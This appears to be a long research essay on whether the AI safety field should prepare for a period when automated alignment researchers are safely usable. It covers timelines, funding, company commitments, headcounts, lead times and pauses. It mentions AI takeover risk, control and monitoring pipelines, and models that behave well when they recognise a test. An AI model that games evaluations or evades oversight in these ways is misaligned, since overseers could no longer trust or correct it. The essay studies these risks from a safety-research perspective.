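Researchers outside the AI companies may be ready for an automation window and still have no suitable AI to use. Cotra says this could happen if a company keeps its best model for internal use, or if it charges a very high price because it wants the computing power to build the next model.

Commenters replying to Nesov disagreed about how likely this is. One argued that no company can keep a large lead, so outsiders will be able to buy nearly the best models and choose their own research. Others answered that companies could use more of their computing power for their own research, or restrict sales because of the danger of cyberattacks. If AI progress accelerates, a 90-day lag could also mean a very large difference in ability. Cotra leans towards expecting open competition at the start of the period and is very uncertain about what follows.

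Outside groups can insure themselves to some extent. Cotra suggests that funders could own AI chips, rent them out in ordinary times and use them for safety research when it matters. They could also hold shares in chip makers, which would probably rise along with the price of computing power. But a funder would still need a company's permission to run its latest model on the chips.

Safety teams inside companies need agreements too. The forecaster suggests that a company could use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities, and could commit a fixed share of its computing power to automated safety research.

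### Whether companies would assign AI labour to alignment

All this preparation could go to waste if companies use their automated researchers for capabilities work. In *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* (2025), Michael Dickens points out that AI companies already employ many people who could do alignment research, but assign only a small percentage of them to it. He expects companies to treat AI workers the same way. With a competitor a few months behind, the leading company will say it can't spare them for alignment.

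Dickens considers the reply that companies will behave differently once AI is nearly dangerous. He would find this more believable if companies were already prioritizing safety over capabilities.

Greenblatt replied that automated alignment research might succeed even if companies don't change their priorities. Suppose a company spends 5% of its resources on alignment now and still does when it has human-level AI. Its alignment workforce would become much more powerful as the problem became harder, so it might keep pace. Greenblatt also thinks that alignment may gain more from extra labour than capabilities research does, because it is less limited by computing power. And alignment researchers might find a solution that continues to work as systems improve, whereas capabilities researchers must keep finding better algorithms. He still guesses that more resources would raise the chance of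 success, and says that a pause of even a few years at roughly human-level AI would massively improve the situation.

Cotra thinks that if the companies' plans fail, the most likely reason is that the companies never make a large shift towards safety. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very able people might assign only 100 of them, or 0.1%, to safety. Under Greenblatt's hypothetical 5%, it would assign 5,000. The only published figure mentioned so far is close to Greenblatt's assumption: Anthropic estimated that safety used about 6% of its research computing power in one week. But that estimate covers one company at a time when AI led only part of the research. Competition could push the share down when AI labour becomes more valuable.

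Greenblatt's argument also depends on AI being about as useful for alignment as for capabilities. The forecast supports this for labour but still puts capabilities ahead overall. If the forecast is right, a constant share might not be enough. Better metrics would partly make up for the shortfall by raising the output of the safety team's AI labour.

Cotra wants companies to raise the share of AI labour that goes to safety gradually, on some kind of schedule, because large corporations are bad at sudden changes. She would also like them to report honestly how they divide their human labour, AI labour and model training between safety and capabilities. A legal minimum for safety's share would be hard to enforce, because regulators would need enough technical knowledge to decide what counts as safety research.

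### Paying for judgement and infrastructure

Africa turns the question of preparation into advice on hiring and funding. He divides alignment research into four kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Example | Africa's view in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a set of benchmarks on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6–12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Within AI's reach in some fields, but slower where results are hard to verify |
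| Making a vague concern precise | Defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it | AI might double people's speed, with no larger jump within 18 months |
| Strategic judgement | Deciding which research direction the field should pursue | Probably the last to be automated |

He advises funders to stop paying for people who mainly carry out specified tasks. He says they should instead fund open-ended technical work and work that makes concerns precise, and build infrastructure that lets the researchers with the best judgement direct much more work. He thinks his own team should concentrate on making concerns precise and on strategic judgement, while building tools to take over the routine tasks. He has low confidence in his recommendation to hire many such people.

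The advice fits the multiplicative model, in which human understanding limits what AI can contribute. It would also suit some no-window worlds, because today's AI can already run experiments under supervision. But junior researchers may develop judgement partly by carrying out experiments themselves, so a field that stopped funding this work could have fewer good research directors a few years later, just when a window opened and they were needed.

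### Which preparation pays without a window

Much of this preparation would also be useful if no window opened:

| Preparation | Value without a window |
|---|---|
| Control evaluations and monitoring pipelines | High: people can use them on a dangerous model that arrives suddenly |
| Methods that improve with computing power | High if people finish them in time and a developer pays for the runs |
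| Precise definitions and research judgement | High: people need both for their own research |
| Documentation and practice with AI tools | Some: new staff and today's AI systems benefit |
| Metrics for sorting thousands of proposals | Low: people never produce that many, though the underlying benchmarks can measure human work |
| A large stock of written projects | Low: people have time for only a few of them |
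| Unfinished agendas | Low unless people can finish them |
| Staff and procedures for directing many agents | Low beyond the use of today's tools |
| Chips and funds held for AI labour | Low, though the chips keep some resale value |
| Company commitments on AI labour for safety | Almost none |

A field that followed the hedging argument would still have good reason to do the work in the first four rows. It would probably neglect the work in the other six, which is window preparation in the strict sense. Much of that work also needs the cooperation of companies and funders, so a few dissenting researchers couldn't do it all themselves.

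## The case for spreading work across scenarios, and what is known of the present split

A field can prepare for several futures when it can't tell which one will happen. The philosopher Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that nobody has enough evidence to name a date for transformative AI, and that a community should therefore divide its work across the possible timelines.

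### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord's median forecast is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves roughly a one-in-ten chance that such AI arrives within three years and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than a century.

One reason to hold such a wide range is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone with a narrow range has to assume that those who disagree are very unlikely to be closer to the truth. Many of these people also have wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading advocate of short timelines, thinks 2028 is the most likely single year for the arrival of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Yet he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then, and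 his 80% interval extends beyond 2050.

Ord warns against using this uncertainty to justify picking a favourite date or waiting until the date is clear. In an interview published in August 2026, he compared the problem to a town beside a volcano. Some experts say it could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right. But if it does nothing else and the eruption takes ten years, it will have wasted time it could have spent building earthworks to divert the lava. Alignment researchers face a similar choice between emergency measures for a model that nobody can control and the slower work of preparing to use automated researchers.

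Ord's main example of slow work is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He used to think there was no time to write another one. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the expected value it would have if it were certain to be in time. A quicker project is better only if its expected value is higher than that, and Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

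The 80% figure covers only the risk of being late. Ord adds that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work today more valuable, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of lateness. The figure also depends on his forecast, and someone who thinks there is an even chance of transformative AI within five years should halve the value of the book. In the interview, Ord said that even with a loss of that size, a project with ten or a hundred times the impact would easily be worth it.

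### Hedging, betting and specialising

Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, which is a tilt in the sense used here. He contrasts this with betting on early arrival. If early arrival has a probability of 20%, for example, a field that devotes 35% of its effort to it is hedging, while one that devotes 95% is betting. Ord doesn't say where hedging becomes betting, so the distinction is more useful for describing extremes than for judging a moderate tilt.

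Ord said in the interview that governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is working on each plausible period, while individuals specialise. He thinks people who can achieve something now should continue, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a position of influence over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. He accepts that a person may choose one period to work on, but thinks it is a mistake to act as if that period were certain and let everyone else make the same choice.

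He also thinks people give too much weight to regret. Someone who spends four years on a project and then sees AI make it obsolete will feel foolish, but the choice may still have been right given what they knew. The same applies to someone who builds a system for checking AI-produced research when no automation window ends up opening.

One commenter on Ord's essay accepted the wide range of dates but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter gave a 25% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated in under two and a half years, and a 50% chance of this in under five. Besides making the arguments from risk and predictability described earlier, the commenter expected work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if timelines turn out to be long, and thought that, in practice, work aimed at long timelines would be less useful if timelines turn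 out to be short.

If all work planned for worlds without an automation window were also useful in worlds with one, the field could concentrate on no-window worlds and lose little. Some of the work, such as control evaluations, is useful in both. But research on containing a dangerous model doesn't produce a stock of written projects or an agreement about who may use a company's computing power, which would help during a window.

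### What a forecast of dates leaves out

Ord forecasts when AI will arrive that could take over if it were misaligned, which is roughly the AI that would close an automation window. His range therefore covers when the window would close, but not when it would open. Someone could be very unsure about the closing date and still be confident that the window will be short, if they expect safe automation and dangerous AI to arrive close together.

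In the interview, Ord gave the same reason to expect that as the forecast described earlier: AI may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. This would shorten the window whatever the date.

A wide range for the length of the window therefore needs its own justification. The argument from disagreement applies well here. When leaders in the field exchanged memos before a summit in 2026, some treated automated alignment research as a workable strategy, while others questioned whether it amounted to more than building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. Near-certainty about either a long window or none would be hard to justify when informed people disagree this much and there are no measurements to settle the question.

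The calculation for the book also has to be adjusted for window preparation. A book fails if it is late, whereas window preparation fails if no window opens, or if one closes before the work is usable. Suppose there is a 20% chance that no window opens and, if one does, a 25% chance of missing it. The preparation then keeps 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, of its expected value. That is a bigger loss than the book's, but it would rule out only preparation that was barely worthwhile to begin with.

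### How Forethought compares 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's January 2026 note also argues against a general rule of favouring early scenarios, but for a different reason. It estimates that the future saved by preventing a takeover would be about 30–50% more valuable in its 2035 scenario than in its 2027 one.

Two Forethought researchers, named in the note as Mia and Will, estimated four probabilities for each scenario and multiplied them to get this figure. Each estimate is conditional on no AI takeover and on avoiding the dangers in the rows above.

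| Probability of | 2027 (Mia / Will) | 2035 (Mia / Will) | 2045 (Mia / Will) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures in how people reflect on values or reconcile them | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
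| **Value of the future, as published** | **0.21 / 0.044** | **0.27 / 0.068** | **0.14 / 0.043** |

Mia and Will disagree widely about the absolute values but agree that 2035 is best. They reason that later arrival tends to bring a slower take-off, which gives institutions more warning and more AI labour to help them respond. Later arrival also gives China more time to catch up, and both think extreme concentration of power is more likely if China leads. For them, 2035 provides much of the extra warning and AI labour, with less risk from China catching up than 2045.

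According to the note, extreme concentration of power is the main thing that lowers the value of the 2027 scenario. But in the table, that row accounts for a small part of the gap between 2027 and 2035, raising the 2035 value by about 5% on Mia's numbers and 8% on Will's. The two rows on values and reflection together raise it by about 25% and 47%. Less extreme concentration of power also affects the row on values, which may explain some of the difference. However, Mia calls her numbers for both values and reflection "illegible guesses", and Will is particularly unsure about reflection, so much of the headline figure depends on very uncertain judgements.

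The last column also has a small inconsistency. Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, but the note gives 0.14. With the higher number, her value for 2035 is about 75% above her value for 2045, instead of the 93% in the note, though the order stays the same.

Forethought has little confidence in the result. Both researchers initially expected longer timelines to lead to a better future, but ended up unsure. They consider the method more important than the numbers.

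### Why workers and funders get different advice

Forethought advises experienced people who can start at once to favour early scenarios, and funders to favour later ones. If automation comes by 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money, because building new organisations and training new researchers takes time.

By 2035 there would be more projects to fund and probably more money for them. According to the note, the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be roughly two to six times as large after eight years.

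Forethought's other reason for advising funders to look later is the possibility of an automation window. A slower take-off makes it more likely that people can hire controlled, human-level AI researchers for an extended period. Once an AI system can do a job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, without having to recruit them. The advice therefore depends partly on the window being long, and a funder who accepted it would have reason to prepare for a long window.

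Forethought gives different advice to people who want to improve the future if humanity avoids a takeover, for example by preventing coups that use AI. It tentatively suggests that they plan for something like 2045, because their work matters only if there is no takeover, which Forethought considers more likely on longer timelines.

### What the note implies for windows

In Forethought's comparison, most of the advantages of later dates come from a slower take-off. The disadvantages come mainly from the delay itself, which gives China time to grow stronger and adds years of exposure to pandemics and war. If two worlds reach full automation in the same year but only one has a long window, that world gets many of the advantages with few of the disadvantages. The note's reasoning therefore suggests that avoiding a takeover is worth more in long-window worlds.

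This can change which work looks best. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of no window, a method for detecting deception was worth 0.28 points and a system for checking AI-produced research was worth 0.24. If the future is worth 30% more in the long-window world, the detection method is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 1.3, or 0.304, and the checking system is worth slightly more, at 0.8 × 0.3 × 1.3, or 0.312. If the future is worth 50% more in that world, the checking system is worth 0.36 and the detection method 0.32.

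The numbers in that example are invented and were close to start with, and Forethought's 30–50% estimate was for dates, not automation windows. But anyone who uses the hedging argument has to address how good the future would be in each world, because leaving this out amounts to assuming that it would be equally good in both.

### Whether the field already leans towards early scenarios

Ord suspects that people who work on the AI transition have gone beyond hedging. He sees many more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. He isn't sure, because he can't see all the work being done.

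Michael Dickens, who doubted that companies would assign AI labour to alignment, reached nearly the opposite view after reviewing the field for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. According to his report's summary, much AI safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, even though forecasts give a 25–75% chance that it arrives within 5 to 10 years. He argues that research works best when there is time to publish, reach agreement and then persuade governments. He wants more people to draft laws and talk to policymakers now.

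Both could be right, because Ord describes what people call for and Dickens describes what they do. A researcher can expect transformative AI by 2030 and still spend three years on a project that won't be useful until 2040. But neither separates work by the length of the automation window. The advocacy Dickens recommends suits early dates, but a law that slowed capabilities research would also lengthen a window. Someone would have to look at where the field's people and money go to find out how it treats windows.

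### Counts of people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work. The author's 2022 figures were 300 and 100. The field is small enough that a few dozen people could make a noticeable difference, but these figures don't show which future each person is preparing for.

In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk agreed to publish their answers to a survey about AI. The median respondent gave 2033 as the year by which there was a 50% chance of AI that could automate over 90% of jobs, and only 22% put the chance at 50% or higher by 2030. Most of them would therefore have little reason to plan only for the next two or three years, although they could still favour weighting work heavily towards those years.

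The same survey asked which areas should get more resources. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average for misaligned AI takeover was −0.14. People with shorter timelines leaned towards giving it more resources, and people with longer timelines towards giving it less. Asked to choose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% of respondents chose technical safety research, while advocacy and policy ranked highest.

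These are opinions about what should change, so they don't show how the field currently divides its effort. The organisers also chose whom to invite, and one critic guessed that the invited group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about the subject. As far as the published results show, nobody asked how long an automation window would last, so a respondent who wants less technical research because automated researchers will do it later can't be told apart from one who considers it already well funded.

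### Counts of research

Another project used a language model to classify 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. It counted 2,328 as AI safety papers. Interpretability was the largest area, with 657 papers, followed by methods for training models to behave as intended, with 457. Scalable oversight had 164, monitoring had 53 and AI control had only 9.

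Scalable oversight, at 7% of the total, is the large category closest to preparing for an automation window, because it would help people check the work of automated researchers. The classification has no separate category for automating alignment research, so a paper counted under interpretability might present either an automated pipeline or a manual method. The count also leaves out blog posts and reports, where much of the discussion of AI control appears.

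The hedging argument could change what specialist safety organisations work on while barely affecting the total number of safety papers. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text the project could retrieve, it linked only 150 to the specialist organisations and funders on its list. The true number is probably higher, because the search could miss some links. Even so, many researchers who write safety papers seem to work outside the community that debates timelines and leverage, and they may choose their topics for ordinary academic reasons.

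The most detailed map of research topics is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which covers papers and blog posts. A companion database estimates how many people work on some of the topics:

| Research topic | Estimated full-time staff | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering what happens inside models | 100–200 | 33 |
| Safeguards that detect and block harmful behaviour | 100 or more | 6 |
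| AI control | 5–50 | 22 |
| AI tools that explain other AI systems | 15–30 | 5 |
| Weaker models supervising stronger ones | 2–20 | 4 |
| Training models to describe their own workings | 2–20 | 2 |
| AI supervising the improvement of other AI | 1–10 | 8 |
| Debate between AI systems | No estimate | 6 |

The database groups the last five topics under the heading "Make AI solve it". The four with headcount estimates total 20 to 80 people. These topics are about the closest match in the database to preparing for an automation window, but they mostly concern using AI to explain or supervise AI. Someone who writes projects for future agents, or who works out how ten people could direct a thousand agents, would be hard to place in any of them.

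The two counts use different boundaries, so dividing those 20 to 80 people by the 600 technical staff in the other count, which gives 3–13%, does not reliably show the share of the field working on such methods. Arb Research counts more than 500 people as working "in some sense" on routine adjustments to models' behaviour during or after training, which would leave almost nobody for everything else. The reviewers also spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so a company could have a complete pipeline for trusted monitoring and not appear in the table.

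### Teams inside the companies

Arb Research also lists the safety teams at the largest AI companies. In a comparison of five companies, the share of staff on safety teams ranges from under 5% to under 1%. The review notes that these figures leave out AI workers. That omission would matter a great deal during an automation window, because a company with a tiny human safety team could assign thousands of automated researchers to that team, or none.

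Google DeepMind is the clearest case of a company assigning people to automated alignment research, since the review lists an engineering team there for that work. According to the review, OpenAI has no named successor to Superalignment, its former team for aligning systems much more capable than people. None of the Anthropic teams listed has automation in its name, but Anthropic published its experiment with agents working on ten alignment failures the following year, so team names are a poor guide to what the teams do.

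Teams also can't show what would happen once AI labour became plentiful. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra in October 2025, companies say their strategy for handling the risks of their research is to move resources to alignment and security, but none had committed to a particular share of AI labour. The lack of a commitment is the most direct evidence that companies haven't prepared for a window, because such a commitment would be useful only if one opened. Wiblin's account predates most of the automation figures that companies published in 2026.

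The companies' plans also resemble each other. The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving told Tom Reed, in an interview recorded in June 2026, that he thinks the plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. If the plans share a weakness, having several companies follow them gives little protection. Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, is pursuing neglected research bets, which is a small example of the spreading of work that Ord recommends.

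### Money and calls for proposals

Funding is harder to trace than headcount. Dickens reports a quick estimate that policy work to put safety ideas into practice gets less than 10% as much funding as research, but he says he made no serious attempt to measure the split between technical research and policy. Even an exact figure wouldn't show how funding is divided between worlds with and without an automation window, because both research and policy work could serve either.

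Calls for proposals at least show what funders ask for. One of the larger public programmes is the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the fund has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. In AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the programme's two goals are to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that don't try.

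Both goals are compatible with almost any automation window. Researchers could meet the first with a safeguard for a model that arrives without warning, or with a way to get safe work out of automated researchers for several years. AISI also offers cloud computing, credits for using AI models, and grants, which ranged from £50,000 to £1 million in 2025. A team could spend those credits on learning to direct many agents or on a conventional experiment, and the published totals would be the same.

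In the conference count, 120 safety papers credited Open Philanthropy, while 10 credited the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. Acknowledgements don't show the size of grants and miss the companies' own spending, but they suggest that one organisation has a great deal of influence over philanthropic research. This matters for the field's future balance because, if that organisation's staff accepted the hedging argument, specialists elsewhere might not be able to make up the difference.

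Funders could learn more about the present split by asking each applicant how useful the project would be if no window opened, and how useful it would be if automated researchers were safely available for four years. The answers would be rough, but they would distinguish a control evaluation, which would be useful in both cases, from a system for managing a thousand agents, which would be useful only in the second. Until somebody collects such answers, nobody can confirm either Ord's suspicion that the field is betting on early arrival or the idea that it has already abandoned window preparation.

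The staff estimates suggest that even a small shift could be harmful. Only 20 to 80 people may work on using AI to explain and supervise AI, in which case the work would go undone if a few dozen of them, or the people who pay their salaries, accepted the hedging argument.

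## Whether the preparation can wait until a window opens

Once automated researchers arrive, they could help build the tools and pipelines that the field neglects today. If they can do so quickly, favoring worlds without an automation window in today's planning would do little harm. But if the preparation still takes months, it could use up most of a short window.

### How lead time uses up a window

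Suppose an automation window lasts *W* months. The preparation has a lead time of *L* months, which is how long it takes to become usable however much AI labour is available. If nobody starts until the window opens, the usable share of the window is

(*W* − *L*) / *W*, or zero if *L* is greater than *W*.

If preparation takes six months, a field that waits for the window to open before starting loses half of a 12-month window and all of a six-month one. In the six-month case, safe automated researchers exist, but nobody is ready to use them before AI becomes dangerous, so the result is much the same as if the window had never opened.

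Neglecting preparation therefore changes the probabilities in the hedging argument. Suppose there is a 20% chance of no window, a 20% chance of a window of six months or less, and a 60% chance of a longer one. If the field has prepared nothing and needs six months to get ready, it has a 40% chance of getting no usable AI labour. The hedging argument then looks stronger than it did at first, but only because people followed it and did not prepare.

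The formula gives every month of the window equal value, which probably overstates the loss. If useful AI labour doubles every three months, starting six months late in a 12-month window loses only 20% of the total labour, not the half that the formula implies. But the early months have a special value, because people can use each model to make the next one safer. A field that misses the first two models has to start with the third, which is more capable and harder to check. Growth in AI labour also doesn't help if the window closes before the preparation is finished.

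Lead times add up when one piece of preparation depends on another. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn points out that a model may behave well because it recognises a test, so researchers need ways to measure or reduce that awareness before they test for alignment. If three steps must be done in sequence and each takes two months, they take six months in total.

### Published estimates of the window's length

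In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that, by default, it might take 12 months to reach a superintelligence that could easily take over the world. Wiblin's summary gives her estimate as "perhaps a year or less" from the automation of AI research. Cotra thinks using AI to make AI safe requires a period of at least six months or a year. If AI became superintelligent within days or weeks of reaching some threshold, people probably wouldn't notice until it was too late.

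Other estimates are similar. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6–12 months, though it disputes their reasoning. Hobbhahn's range, described earlier, is three months to three years. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* cites an analysis by Tom Davidson implying that "mere months" could separate roughly human-level AI from far more capable AI. In *AI 2027*, the steps from a superhuman programmer to superintelligence also come within months of one another.

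Greenblatt's figures for the time available for safety work depend on political will. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months.

The table shows how much of each window an unready field could use:

| Window | Where the figure comes from | 3-month lead time | 6-month lead time | 12-month lead time |
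|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Low end of Hobbhahn's range | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | Low end of the critical period | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 months | High end of Greenblatt's Plan C | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 12 months | Cotra's default path | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 years | High end of Hobbhahn's range | 92% | 83% | 67% |
| 10 years | Greenblatt's Plan A | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Preparation can wait in the last two rows. In the other rows, an unprepared field could lose between a quarter of the window and all of it. Most of the estimates that don't assume government action fall in this range, but they come from people who read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

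Most of these periods begin when AI automates AI research, which could happen before the automation window opens. Cotra describes an unlucky case in which AI systems spend six months or a year making their successors learn more efficiently but are no good at anything else, including safety research. Everyone would know that AI was accelerating AI research, but no window would be open. The window may also close before superintelligence arrives, since a less capable system could be dangerous. But some kinds of alignment research may be ready for automation before AI research as a whole. On balance, the window could easily be shorter than the published estimates suggest.

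### What AI labour barely speeds up

How long preparation takes during a window depends on how much of it AI can do. Suppose people would need 12 months without AI. If nine of those months are programming and analysis, and AI does that part ten times as fast, the whole job takes 3.9 months. If only three months are programming and analysis, it takes 9.3 months, and it would still take nine even if AI were infinitely fast. Much of the disagreement about waiting is therefore about how much of the preparation AI can't speed up.

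Hobbhahn gives three examples of such work. A single improvement to hardware or physical security can take months or years. Changing an organisation's culture usually takes as long, and he thinks AI companies may need to move from the habits of a start-up towards those of a military. Finally, if a safety method requires large-scale training, its supporters have to persuade the company to give up computing power just when everyone wants it, and they probably need to start well in advance.

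Some alignment projects could need a great deal of computing power. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* quotes an Anthropic paper on finding features, the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts. The researchers thought that finding all the features in their model would take much more computation than training it had. An automated researcher might write the code for such a project in a day, but someone would still have to provide the chips to run it.

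*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* extends this argument to automated alignment research as a whole. It criticises what it calls the "big" claim, that AI capability is the bottleneck in alignment research, so productivity will rise along with the danger. It argues that structural barriers, not intelligence, are the main limit, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. If so, better models won't shorten the lead time much.

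This is a position paper, so it is better evidence that these barriers exist than for any estimate of how long they take to overcome. But the case for preparing early holds even if institutions aren't the main limit. Six months of unavoidable institutional work would use up half of a 12-month window even if intelligence limited everything after that.

Funders could be just as slow. Rob Wiblin told Cotra that if he led Open Philanthropy, he might hesitate for a long time before committing billions of dollars to AI labour. He would worry that the signs of rapid progress were misleading and that he would waste $10 billion. Cotra agreed that this was plausible.

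She described two ways it could go. In the first, AI would already be doing much of the funder's own work by then, giving its AI team the labour of 1,000 people instead of the 45 it had in 2025. The staff would know from experience how useful AI was and could decide quickly. In the second, AI would be excellent at technical safety research but bad at judging grants, so the same small staff would have to make a huge decision about systems that had been little help in their own jobs. Waiting for AI to help with preparation works only in the first case.

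People also have to decide whether they can trust AI to do the preparation. A developer can't safely let a new model build its own monitoring system without some way to check the result. The developer could use an older, trusted model for this, but someone has to establish that trust beforehand. *Automation collapse* argues that if people validate automated alignment research by testing it empirically, they will still have to assure its safety themselves, much as they would for methods designed by humans.

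Forethought's 2025 paper *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* discusses which problems can wait for an aligned superintelligence to solve them. Learning to use automated researchers safely is especially unsuited to waiting, because people need at least some of that knowledge before they can rely on those researchers.

### What can wait, and what becomes obsolete

The case for waiting is strongest for software. If Africa is right that AI will soon carry out almost all well-specified research tasks, a tool that takes a team half a year to write today might take a few days. Cotra adds that once AI is good at AI research, people could direct it to fix its own weaknesses, for example by training a version that is better at moral philosophy. Doing this with today's systems may not be worth the effort.

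There is some evidence that AI can do this kind of development. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the 2026 study of ten alignment failures described earlier, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose both the training methods and the data.

Early tools also go out of date. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full paper on the study, notes that people have to adapt benchmarks to each model, because the same tasks are easier for more capable models. Someone who built a set of benchmarks in 2026 for a window in 2030 would have to replace much of it by then. Carlsmith lists premature effort among the practical concerns about using AI for AI safety.

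Hobbhahn expects AI systems as capable as top safety researchers to make almost all the preparation he recommends obsolete. He still recommends it because he wants safety work to have a head start of at least a few months or years, so that people can use each AI system to make the next one safer.

A tool can be worth building even if it is soon obsolete. Suppose a team finishes a monitoring pipeline before a 12-month window opens, and automated researchers replace it after three months. The pipeline still provides three months of monitored research, including the work on its replacement. But it has to be working when the window opens. If the window opens five years later than the team expected, they may have to rebuild the pipeline several times before then.

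Whether to start now depends on both how long the work takes and how long it lasts. The judgements in this table are rough:

| Preparation | How much AI could speed it up | How long it stays useful | Sensible timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software for running and monitoring agents | A great deal | Months | Keep a basic version working |
| Benchmarks and metrics | Partly, because people must decide what counts as success | Months for test questions, years for definitions | Agree on definitions now and write most questions later |
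| Written projects | A great deal once the question is clear | A year or two | Keep a short, current list |
| Practice in directing agents | Little | Years, with some relearning | Start now |
| Agreements on computing power and access to models | Little | Years, if companies honour them | Start now |
| Secure buildings and hardware | Little | Years | Start now |

The unfinished theories that Nesov wants people to work on may also stay useful. A new model doesn't make a theory obsolete, though someone may show that the theory is wrong.

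Much of the software can wait until a window opens, but most of the institutional work can't. That work includes practice in directing large numbers of agents and agreements about AI labour, which are among the preparations with the least value if no window opens. This is a problem for the hedging argument, because a field that plans only for no-window worlds has the least reason to do the work that is hardest to catch up on later.

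### How long organisations take to adopt AI tools

The evidence on adoption is thin and mixed. In the fastest example, Anthropic reported that the share of its own research led by Claude rose to 26% in six months. But Anthropic builds the model, controls the computers it runs on and has strong commercial reasons to use it. A small safety organisation has fewer engineers and may get the model later.

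A commenter on Hobbhahn's post, who was raising money for an organisation to automate safety research, gave a much slower estimate. The commenter said the main obstacle was the lack of infrastructure for using existing models, and that setting it up "could take over 2 years". At that rate, an unready organisation would miss a 12-month window completely and could use at most a third of a three-year one. Two years is probably too long for many teams now, because the commenter's fundraising gave them a reason to emphasise the work involved, and AI coding tools have improved since the comment appeared in 2025.

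People can also adopt a tool without benefiting from it. Cotra described a randomised trial by METR in which software developers who could use AI worked more slowly than those who couldn't. She didn't expect that to remain true, and Anthropic's staff have since told METR that AI makes them many times as productive. The trial measured performance while the staff estimated their own, so the two results don't show how much the effect has changed. A safety team shouldn't assume that buying access to a better model will speed up its work immediately.

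Each time a new model becomes available, safety teams could record how long it takes for automated research with that model to produce a result they are willing to rely on. If this typically takes six weeks, it would be fairly safe to leave some preparation until later. If it takes six months, waiting would be a serious risk even in a 12-month window. Teams could also compare these times across models to see whether better AI is shortening the delay.

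### Lengthening the window

People can also try to make the window longer, and the industry support for a slowdown described earlier makes this a real possibility. If a pause adds *D* months to the window, an unready field has *W* + *D* − *L* usable months, or none if that is negative.

If the window lasts 12 months and preparation has a lead time of six months, the field gets six usable months with no pause and no advance preparation. Either a six-month pause or finishing the preparation before the window opens would raise that to 12. The preparation might occupy a few dozen people, whereas a pause requires rival companies to agree or the leading company to give up some of its lead.

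If the window is shorter than the lead time, an unready field also spends part of any pause preparing. Suppose the window would last three months, the lead time is six, and developers pause for four, which extends the window to seven months. The unready field gets one usable month, while a field that prepared beforehand gets all seven.

Several published plans assume pauses of about this length. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* treats a coordinated pause of more than four months as one possible endpoint of a developer's plan. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that the leading company is responsible and willing to slow down for several months. A safety team that had nothing ready could spend most of such a pause getting organised.

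An unprepared field may still need a pause more than a prepared one, even if it uses the time less well. The first few months of automated alignment research may reduce risk more than later ones, so going from no usable months to four could matter more than going from 12 to 16.

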